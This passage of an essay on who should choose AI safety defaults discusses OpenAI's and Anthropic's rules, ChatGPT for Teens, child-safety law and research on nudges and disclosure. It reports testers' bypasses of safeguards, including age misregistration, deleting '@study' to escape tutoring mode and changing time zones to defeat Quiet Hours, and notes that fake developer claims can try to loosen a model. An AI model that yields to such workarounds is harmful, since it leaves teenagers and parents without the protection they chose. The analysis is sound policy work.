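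Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote. This matters more because OpenAI has a stake in the result. A laboratory earns more when people use its product more, and it loses when the product is involved in a lawsuit. The 2025 Spec listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. OpenAI has also said it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. That promise is useful, but outsiders would struggle to tell if the company broke it.

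### What Anthropic lets others switch

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, also separates fixed limits from adjustable defaults. In the version published in January 2026, a short list of hard constraints applies regardless of instructions. Developers, whom Anthropic calls operators, can change or restrict most other behaviours. They can also expand or restrict what their users can change, but can't give users more power than operators have.

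Users can change some defaults without the developer's help. They can ask Claude to swear, to give harsh feedback, or to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of danger.

Claude is supposed to examine a request to loosen its behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful. For example, if a message in a user's text claims to come from the developer, Claude can safely follow it when it asks for less swearing, but should be wary when it asks for more. This makes sense where the main risk is harm to people outside the conversation, because missing out on an answer is less serious than the harm a stranger could suffer if a false claim loosened the model.

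Caution can also do harm. If a developer tells a model to avoid all talk of suicide, a desperate user could be left without help. Anthropic therefore limits what developers may restrict. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

OpenAI relies more on ranked rules, and Anthropic more on the model's character and judgement. Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened this gap. With ranked rules, a developer can look up whether an instruction will work. Judgement works better in cases that no rule covers, but the developer may not find out how Claude handles such a case until a customer encounters it.

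### The developer

The simplest argument for letting developers choose is that they know their own products. OpenAI gives them broad latitude for another reason. It expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out to competitors.

Competition may well discourage developers from being too strict, because users notice refusals and can go elsewhere. It does much less to discourage them from being too loose, because the person harmed may not be a customer. It also doesn't help pupils using a history app that their school picked.

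Competition also works poorly if users don't know what the developer chose. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules in its own consumer products. It encourages developers to do the same but doesn't require it, and suggests that users who want transparency can use ChatGPT instead.

Some developers never choose a setting. A developer who hasn't heard of Gemini's adjustable filters gets the default, "off", which in effect leaves the decision to Google.

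Even people who know about a default may not know how to use it. Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2017), in *Default neglect in attempts at social influence*, asked people to steer others towards a particular option by deciding whether to make it the default. The participants included managers and students of law, business and medicine. Across 11 samples and 2,844 people, only 50.8% made the target option the default, about what chance would produce. Practice and feedback didn't make them use defaults systematically, and most didn't believe that defaults had much effect on average.

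Jung, Sun and Nelson (2018) replied with *People can recognize, learn, and apply default effects in social influence*. Zlatev and colleagues answered that the neglect persisted over time and across contexts. They disagree partly about which situations are typical, so neither result gives a rate that you could apply to developers.

The experiments also tested whether people can use a default to steer others. This is a different skill from working out what suits them, and a developer needs both. For example, a developer may rightly want children to use a careful mode but mistakenly leave it off by default. A large laboratory can run a trial instead of relying on intuition, but a developer with 40 users can't.

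### The user

An adult who risks only their own time or feelings has a better claim to decide than anyone else. OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at the guideline level partly to avoid being paternalistic.

A default applies to people who haven't chosen a setting. Letting users decide therefore means either requiring everyone to choose, with the benefits and drawbacks of an active choice, or inferring a default from what earlier users did. A laboratory that infers the default still decides whose behaviour to count, and heavy users leave more evidence of their preferences than people who stopped after trying the product twice.

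Users also have no particular right to decide what happens to other people. A user who wants an agent to send emails without asking is accepting a risk on behalf of all their contacts. The case for letting users set the default is therefore good for tone, swearing and frank talk about their own health, but it weakens as more of the harm falls on other people.

### A default assigned by estimated age

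AI labs are least likely to let users choose their own safety settings when those users are teenagers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 while facing a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI assigns users to it based on their stated and estimated ages. A control called "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

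In October, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The rating comes from *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. TechRadar reported the finding on 15 October in *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*.

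Its testers found a serious weakness in how accounts get the teen default. They registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days in the voice of young adolescents, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on account age and usage patterns, but missing an age that the user has stated is harder to excuse.

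OpenAI's plan had been to use the under-18 version whenever there was doubt, according to CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants a stricter rule, under which anyone not verified as an adult counts as under age. An invented example shows what that would involve. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to teenagers:

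- An estimator that catches 60% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 4% of the adults protects 30 teenagers and inconveniences 38 adults.
- Treating everyone as a teenager until they prove otherwise protects all 50, but makes all 950 adults verify their age.

The stricter rule protects 20 more teenagers but burdens 912 more adults, or about 46 adults for each extra teenager. That could be worth it if verification takes a minute and the teen version prevents serious harm. It looks worse if many adults have no suitable documents or don't want to give them to an AI company, or if the teen version does little to protect teenagers.

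The assessment gives some reason to doubt the protection. Psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts where a good reply would direct a teenager to help. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, and the share that offered any professional or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. The share that told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings didn't necessarily cause these changes.

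ChatGPT's other protections mostly worked. It consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The rating therefore mainly reflects how well the product responds to a crisis and keeps its promises to parents. It shows that turning a protection on by default achieves little if the protection works poorly, not that a cautious default for teenagers is a bad idea.

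OpenAI's age system was also meant to support a looser version for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December, on the principle of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI postponed this "adult mode" to early 2026, then postponed it again. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Adults who want the looser version have no setting to change, even if they have a good claim to decide for themselves. There is a case for waiting, because the safety of a looser version depends on how well the age check keeps children out.

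### Parents

Parents know their child and, unlike the laboratory, have nothing to gain from extra use of the product. They can judge that one 16-year-old needs frank information about drugs and that another would be better off without it. BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* reported in 2025 that parents could switch off the teen content filters, set quiet hours, and disable voice and image generation.

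A parent can change the default only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time, although the parent gets a notification. Teenagers with uninvolved parents, who may need protection most, keep the laboratory's default, so that default is important even in a system that gives parents the final say.

Some of the parents' controls are also weak. Study Hours lets a parent choose when new chats start in a tutoring mode, which gives hints instead of answers. It works by adding "@study" to the teenager's messages, and a teenager who deletes the word goes back to ordinary ChatGPT. When the testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes the feature as "a default, not a lock". Quiet Hours is closer to a lock, but a teenager can get around it by changing the device's time zone.

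A teenager doing homework already wants to leave the default, even without the company persuasion that people usually worry about. A pop-up offering "Show me the answer" makes leaving easier. OpenAI describes this option as giving teenagers agency over how they learn. That is reasonable for a 17-year-old two weeks before an exam, but the option is not much use to a parent who set the hours because of last term's grades.

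Teenagers can change other settings that bear on safety. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that they can make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. These style choices may also affect how attached a lonely teenager becomes to it.

Safety alerts raise a harder question about parents' authority. The testers held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI told them that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That delay explains only some of the missing alerts, because some accounts had been linked for longer.

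One of the testers' fictional teenagers, a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants faster and more detailed alerts, which is probably right for most families but could be dangerous for this girl. A default that always alerts the parent assumes that the parent is safe, which an AI laboratory usually can't check. Sending such cases to a trained person first would be slower and more expensive, but it would avoid that assumption.

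### What the company gains

ChatGPT for Teens is a useful case for studying how a laboratory's incentives affect its defaults, because one company chose all of them for the same users at the same time. The content filter is strict and teenagers can't change it, but the data settings are loose. OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out, and memory and personalised advertising were also on when the testers created teen accounts. The testers saw no advertisements, and OpenAI says on its help pages that teenagers won't get any, but its legal documents contain no such commitment.

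You would expect this pattern from a company that fears a scandal over content and benefits from data. It could also have a more innocent explanation. OpenAI built the teen version on the ordinary one and may simply have left the data settings unchanged, and it may sincerely think that training on a teenager's homework does no harm. Either way, the company has little reason to revisit the choice, because it is unlikely to be sued for using a chat to improve a model.

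Outside assessment can supply some of the missing pressure. Common Sense Media announced in January 2026 that it and OpenAI would work together on protections for young people, so it isn't simply an opponent of the company. Its rating nine months later got wide attention but couldn't change any settings.

### The public

A loose setting can harm people who don't use the system and so can't change the setting themselves. Asking the public is one way to give them a say. In 2025 OpenAI ran a "collective alignment" survey, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world judged how its models should respond to difficult requests. OpenAI found that their views mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed the Spec in some of the places where they didn't.

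Anthropic had tried something similar in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In both exercises the laboratory chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the public had only an advisory role.

It might be unwise to give surveys a larger role. Most respondents can't know how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Majorities can also favor defaults that harm minorities. For example, a default that blocks sexual health questions might poll well but be bad for the people who need to ask them. What people say they want from a setting may not match how they use it, as Yan's study of agent permissions suggested.

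The public is better placed to judge the trade-off behind a default than to choose the default itself. Few people could say whether a filter should block "medium" content, but many could say roughly how many refused harmless questions they would accept to prevent one harmful answer, if they were told what the questions and the answer were about. A laboratory could survey the public for that judgement and use its own measurements to find the setting that fits, so respondents would not need to understand classifiers.

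### What the law already requires

Regulators can make binding decisions about defaults, which courts can enforce. Most existing law on defaults concerns personal data. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires that, by default, a company process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. In 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default. The UK's code on children's data requires high-privacy settings by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default.

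The European rule gives the company a lot of discretion, because the company also defines the purpose. The company doesn't need to keep chatbot conversations for training if the purpose is to answer questions, but it arguably does if the purpose is to improve the model.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to offer adults tools for seeing less of certain legal content, such as posts that encourage self-harm, and to ask each registered adult at the earliest opportunity whether to keep or change the default. The company still chooses the default, though some members of the House of Lords had wanted the tools on from the start. The duty applies to platforms where users see each other's posts, so it wouldn't normally cover a private conversation with a chatbot, but chatbot companies could easily ask the same question at sign-up.

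California has gone further with chatbots. Since January 2026, its companion chatbot law has required operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. These reminders must be on by default and appear at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The law doesn't define a continuing interaction. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, both in very long chats, and none in three-hour sessions that testers split between several chats. It is also debatable whether the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT.

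A duty that depends on what the operator knows also rewards operators for not finding out. When a user said they were 13, ChatGPT replied to them as a 13-year-old, but the account stayed registered to an adult. A court might have to decide whether the replies or the registration show what the operator knew.

According to the same assessment, a newer California law will require personalised advertising and the other data settings to be off for the state's teenagers, who shouldn't be able to turn them back on, so for them this is a fixed limit. The law's future may depend partly on federal policy. Common Sense Media says a White House executive order would stop states passing their own laws on children and AI. The December 2025 order is narrower than that, because its plan for a federal law to override state laws makes an exception for child safety.

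### Fixing limits where companies oppose the default

Willis's work on overdrafts suggests that the law can leave a cautious default alone if the company is happy with it, but should set a limit that nobody can switch off if the company has a strong motive to undo the default. California's rule on teenagers' data fits this approach well because OpenAI benefits from the data, it speaks to the users every day, and a teenager loses very little when the setting stays off.

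A company's opposition to a default does not reliably show what users want. Many people left the overdraft default, and many declined Britain's home internet filters. A mandatory limit might have suited most of the overdraft customers, whereas a compulsory filter would have overruled parents who preferred to supervise their children. A regulator who looked only at how many people left the default would have treated the two cases alike.

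Legal limits are also slow to change. Anthropic introduced a block on biology questions in Fable 5 and narrowed it the same year. If a regulator had written the first version into law, students might have been unable to get answers about enzymes for years. A law that specifies the harm to prevent, such as serious help with a biological weapon, will stay useful longer than one that specifies a filter setting, because the laboratory can improve the filter without asking permission.

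The law can also regulate how developers let people change a default, without taking away the choice. It could forbid developers from putting a "Get fuller answers" button under every refusal, or require them to present the choice as neutrally as Apple's tracking prompt does. It could also make them publish how many people change each default and which settings they choose instead. These rules suit risks that adults mostly take for themselves, where the objection to limiting their choice is strongest.

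For severe harm to others, regulating how users switch away from the default isn't enough, and laboratories already impose fixed limits voluntarily. Those limits should also be set in law because a laboratory can loosen its own rules when a competitor does, and the people at risk would have no say in it.

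## Libertarian paternalism and the disclosure of defaults

A default steers people but, unlike a fixed limit, leaves them a choice. The best-known defence of this is libertarian paternalism, the view that an institution may guide people towards what it judges good for them if they stay free to choose otherwise.

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argue for it roughly as follows:

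1. Someone has to decide what happens when people don't choose.
2. That decision influences people, whatever the reason behind it.
3. People often choose badly by their own standards, so they can't always correct a poor starting point.
4. The setter should therefore pick the starting point that will make people better off, and keep it easy to leave.

Their example is a cafeteria director who finds that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She can arrange the food to benefit her customers, at random, or to make them as obese as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two. As evidence that people choose badly, they describe a study in which employees compared the likely retirement income from three unnamed portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of the employee's colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio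 to the median one.

Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" in two senses. They first define a policy as paternalistic if its goal is to make people better off by influencing their choices. Later they write that paternalism "in the form of effects on individual choices" is often unavoidable. Only the effects are unavoidable, since a company that picks a default to save money influences people just as much without being paternalistic in the first sense. A critic writing for Cato Unbound, an online forum, thinks calling paternalism inevitable is itself a kind of framing, because people tend to accept a description as they find it.

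Requiring people to make an active choice seems to remove the need for a default. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this requirement is itself an arrangement the employer selects, and a partly paternalistic one, since many employees would rather not have to choose. Their reply shows that whoever designs the choice remains responsible for the design, but not that there has to be a default. Google, for example, could have Gemini return an error whenever a developer leaves the filter setting blank. In practice, a laboratory does need defaults for behaviours such as swearing or harsh feedback, because it would otherwise have to ask every new user dozens of questions before the first conversation.

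### Shaping a choice and giving reasons

In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguished persuading people with facts and arguments from shaping their choices by exploiting inattention or loss aversion. They think a deliberate arrangement of options differs morally from an accidental one, even if both influence people equally. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their view that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Hausman and Welch accept that a warm smile may influence people more than a sound argument even when we mean to persuade, but they still see a large difference between aiming to persuade people and aiming to shape their choices.

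One reply is that a director who knows how the order of dishes affects people can no longer arrange them by accident, because even leaving the desserts at the front is now a decision. That seems right, and it justifies making a choice, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered because it doesn't justify relying on people's failure to notice that choice.

Whether a default bypasses reasoning also depends on why people keep it. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 studies, separates three cases. People who know they can refuse but don't think refusing is worth the effort keep their autonomy. People who take the default as advice may wrongly believe that someone chose it for their needs. A default that works through a cognitive bias damages autonomy most.

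A developer who keeps "block some" because Google has tested its filters is relying on the company's expertise, much as a patient relies on a doctor's. This is sound only if Google chose the setting because it suits developers. If Google chose it to save money, or if nobody has reviewed it for years, the developer is mistaking the default for a recommendation. Hausman and Welch's objection is therefore much weaker when the company honestly publishes its reason for the default.

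### Whether a setter can know what people want

Thaler and Sunstein count a choice as a mistake if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect willpower. According to an interview heading in socialscience.international's *Libertarian Paternalism*, the economist Robert Sugden objects that nobody has explained how to find these true preferences. Such preferences may not exist. Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that behavioural economists have found people lack a stable ranking of their options, so it's inconsistent to use such a ranking as the standard for correcting them.

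The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman add that, beyond people's preferences, a setter would need to know how strong each bias is, how biases interact, how people differ, and what they already do to correct themselves. A developer who turns off a laboratory's filter may look careless but may have built a better check of their own. A stricter default would then address a problem the developer had already solved.

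However, a setter can recognise that some outcomes are worse than others without ranking them all. Thaler and Sunstein judge that saving too little for retirement is usually worse for people than saving too much. Similarly, almost nobody wants a coding agent to delete a live database without being asked. The objection also applies to permissive defaults, since Google doesn't know what each developer really wants when it chooses "off". It is a good reason to test defaults and keep them easy to change, but not a reason to prefer permissive ones. It is strongest on matters of taste, such as how gory a crime story should be, because a laboratory has little evidence about these except users' choices, which the default may have influenced.

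The *Cato Unbound* critic also fears that small steps could lead from automatic enrolment to compulsory saving, and cites smoking bans, which began on aeroplanes and spread to bars and restaurants. AI companies have both tightened and loosened their limits. Cohere removed its OFF position, while Google changed its default from filtering to not filtering. Limits can tighten over time, but these cases don't suggest that having a default makes that likely.

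### Whether a default works only when unnoticed

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If a school tells its pupils that it has arranged the food to improve their diet, they may be less likely to go along with it. Bovens still didn't think the school must put up a sign saying so. His test is whether a watchful person could spot each instance of the nudge and complain about it.

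This test explains why subliminal images are worse than a cafeteria layout. Even if a government announced that it uses such images, viewers still couldn't tell when they were seeing one, so announcing a general policy is not enough.

A safety setting can pass Bovens's test for one person and fail it for another. A careful developer can look up the default in Google's documentation, but a pupil using the history app can't see the setting and may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. If the filter is off, there is no refusal to investigate. Even a watchful pupil therefore depends on someone else to disclose the default.

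Bovens also worries that people who are constantly nudged may become less able to run their own lives, although he admits this is hard to test. The equivalent for AI safety settings would be a developer who accepts every default and never learns which harms the product could cause.

### Companies and strangers

Thaler and Sunstein apply their argument to private institutions as well as governments. But a company may choose a strict default to avoid lawsuits or a loose one to keep customers, in which case their argument counts against the default. Schmidt's *Power to nudge* describes the related fear that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control. Users have even less control over a laboratory than citizens have over a government, because they can only complain or leave and cannot vote it out.

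Consent can weaken the objection to a paternalistic default. Bovens thinks that someone who chooses to work for an openly paternalistic company has little reason to object when it puts the healthy food first. The same reasoning largely applies to a customer who picks a laboratory because of its reputation for caution, but not to a pupil whose school picked the app.

A default that protects other people isn't paternalistic, because its purpose isn't to benefit the person it influences. The usual objection to paternalism, that adults know their own interests best, therefore doesn't apply.

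The libertarian half of the argument also becomes weaker, because an easy opt-out protects people whom the default doesn't suit, but not strangers whom they might harm after opting out.

Bovens is more uneasy about nudging people for society's benefit than about helping them do what they already want, because the first kind of nudge may leave them worse off. Honesty is therefore more important when a nudge serves society. If a laboratory wants users to accept extra refusals for other people's safety, it should tell them so and not describe the filter as protection for them.

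### Experiments with a warning

If Bovens is right that nudges work best in the dark, a laboratory that disclosed its defaults would lose much of their effect. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues 2017), first published in 2015, tested whether disclosure weakens defaults by asking *New York Times* readers and alumni of an American university to complete a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life. The article gives the sample as both 758 and 1,027, but slides from a talk by one of the researchers (Hagmann 2014, *Warning*) list 216 readers and 543 alumni, a total close to the lower figure.

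For five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, the form had a preselected answer that favoured either comfort or a longer life. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form. Others learned afterwards and then filled in a second form with nothing preselected. The table shows the average share of answers that favoured comfort.

| When participants learned about the default | Comfort preselected | Longer life preselected | Gap in percentage points |
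|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open about defaults "with little diminution" in their effect. That is generous, because the effect was 43% smaller among people who were told in advance. In that group, it was statistically significant for the overall average but for only one of the five treatments individually. Still, the effect clearly didn't depend entirely on secrecy.

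The warning may also have weakened the default by telling participants that others were getting the opposite one, which left them no reason to read the preselected answers as advice. That wouldn't apply to most safety settings. A laboratory that disclosed it had chosen a default deliberately would leave the endorsement effect in place and might even strengthen it.

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar went further by telling people how the default was meant to influence them. In one of their seven experiments, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. With no explanation, 100% had whipped cream when it came by default and 6% when they had to ask for it. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%.

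Another experiment tested whether people resist a default that serves the setter. Steffel and colleagues asked 817 people to imagine choosing from 14 energy-saving features for a rented flat. The landlord said he wanted them to choose these features either to help the environment or to get a tax break, and explained the default's influence either before or after they chose. People took an average of 11.2 features when these were the default and 5.5 when they weren't. The default was just as effective when the explanation came first and when the landlord wanted a tax break.

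The explanation did change what people thought of the landlord. They rated the ethics of his conduct 5.0 on a seven-point scale if he explained the default before they chose and 4.4 if he explained it afterwards. They were also more willing to deal with him again. A laboratory that discloses a self-serving default could therefore improve its reputation without giving up much of the benefit.

Making people think about both options worked better than warning them. When participants had to write down why they might prefer the basic or the upgraded version of each feature, the gap between the two defaults fell from 4.4 features to 2.4. Simply making people wait a minute had no such effect. White and colleagues found that extra time weakened a default, but they compared it with a two-second limit.

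*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants were paid €10 and could donate part of it to climate protection. Some saw a default donation of €8, with a message that the default might influence them, a message that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, both messages, or neither. Lemken reports that people gave €1.82 on average without a default, €2.95 with an unexplained default, and about €3 with either message alone. None of the messages significantly changed the default's effect, although an earlier working paper by Bruns and colleagues called the results for the message about influence "somewhat inconclusive".

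### What the warnings left out

Later studies mostly agree with these results. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, found only one experiment with a default and real stakes in which disclosing the default weakened its effect. There, the share of people who gave some of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. In a few others, a message increased compliance.

Many participants may not have noticed or understood the message. Michaelsen reports that in several studies only about half or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out. If so few people notice or understand a warning, the default's continued effect is better evidence of bad notices than of informed consent.

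The stakes were also low, whereas a developer whose customers are leaving because of refusals has more to lose than 50 cents. The researchers usually set the default themselves, and online participants depend on researchers for payment, so they may treat a disclosed default as an instruction. Developers don't need Google's approval in this way.

People may react more strongly to learning about a default if it conflicts with what they want. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reported that people who learned of such a default became more interested in recording their own wishes about medical care, partly because they resented the pressure. A notice might therefore be most helpful to the users whom a setting suits least, even if it barely changes the average response.

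The experiments give laboratories little excuse for secrecy, but suggest that disclosure won't protect people from a badly chosen default. De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that how easily people can resist a nudge has little to do with whether they can find out about it. For example, someone who strongly dislikes whipped cream will refuse it even without a sign disclosing the nudge, and others may take it even after reading the sign.

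### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies to disclose information usually fail. Lawmakers like such laws because they seem cheap and leave people free to choose, but the laws work only if lawmakers ask for the right facts, companies present them clearly, and customers notice, read, understand and use them.

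In their view, shorter notices wouldn't solve the problem, because people receive far too many notices and the decisions are complicated. Many people would also rather not decide. Worse, a disclosure law can let politicians feel that they have dealt with a problem that needed a stronger rule.

There is good evidence that people ignore long legal documents. When Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops, only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Notices that do work may widen inequalities. Marotta-Wurgler and Tamar Kricheli-Katz argue in a new article, discussed in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), that disclosure rules may not affect all consumers equally. An experienced developer would probably get more from a notice about safety settings than a hobbyist would.

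Defenders of disclosure make two main replies. Some, such as the legal scholar Ryan Bubb, think the failure of many badly designed notices doesn't justify giving up on better ones. For online defaults, *Transparent by choice* (2022) contrasts the usual mass of convoluted legal information with a plain statement of the default's purpose that the setter volunteers. This is a fair point about design, but people are still likely to ignore a clear notice if it is one of fifty.

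The other reply is that disclosure can work even if customers ignore it. In a 2014 review, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Russell Golman found that it often changes the disclosing companies' behaviour more than their customers'. The standard example was Los Angeles, which began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and found no convincing health benefit after accounting for an earlier salmonella outbreak.

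For safety settings, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right about most users, who won't study a notice before asking a chatbot for help with an essay. Their argument is less persuasive for developers, who have fewer settings to check and may be responsible for thousands of users. A public notice also gives journalists, regulators and researchers something to check. If Google had to publish its reasons each time it changed a default, they could ask whether the model's safety training had improved enough to justify turning the filters off.

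### What a useful notice would contain

A good notice would need only five facts. The table uses invented details to show how a laboratory might give these facts to the developer of the history app, and how the developer might give them to a pupil.

| Fact | Notice to the developer | Notice to the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Violence filter: "block some" | This app blocks some violent content |
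| Who set it | The laboratory; you haven't changed it | The company that makes the app |
| Why | It prevents graphic threats but also blocks some history questions | Some pupils are as young as 11 |
| What changes on switching | At "block few", 40 of last week's 55 blocked questions would have got an answer | Your teacher can allow more detail about wars |
| Last altered | 3 March, when you moved to a new model; previously "off" | 3 March |

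Hansen's *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* calls a nudge transparent if people can work out who designed it, what it is for and how it works. The first three facts would largely meet that standard. But a developer could know all three and still, much like Roshan's employees, have no idea whether to switch, so the notice should describe the consequences of switching, including any rise in harmful answers. Otherwise the developer will see only the benefit of a looser filter.

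When a company discloses a default, its reason for choosing that default is the easiest part to make misleading. In the rented-flat experiment, people chose fewer features overall when the landlord admitted wanting a tax break, so a company has a motive to leave out its own interests. A regulator could require the notice to name everyone the default is meant to benefit, including the company, and could check the notice against the company's internal records.

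The date would alert developers when a new model changed their default, as happened with Gemini. The previous default should appear beside it so that developers can tell whether the filter became stricter or looser.

The laboratory should show this notice only when it is relevant, since developers already get many notices that nobody reads. If a filter is strict, a good time to show the notice is when the filter refuses a request, provided that the notice doesn't push people to loosen it. A filter that is off never refuses anything, so the developer should see the notice before launching a product and whenever the default changes. For settings with serious consequences, the laboratory could also ask the developer to write a sentence about why each position might suit the product, since a similar task nearly halved the default's effect in Steffel and colleagues' experiment. Before relying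 on these measures, the laboratory should test whether developers who have read the notice can say which position they are using.
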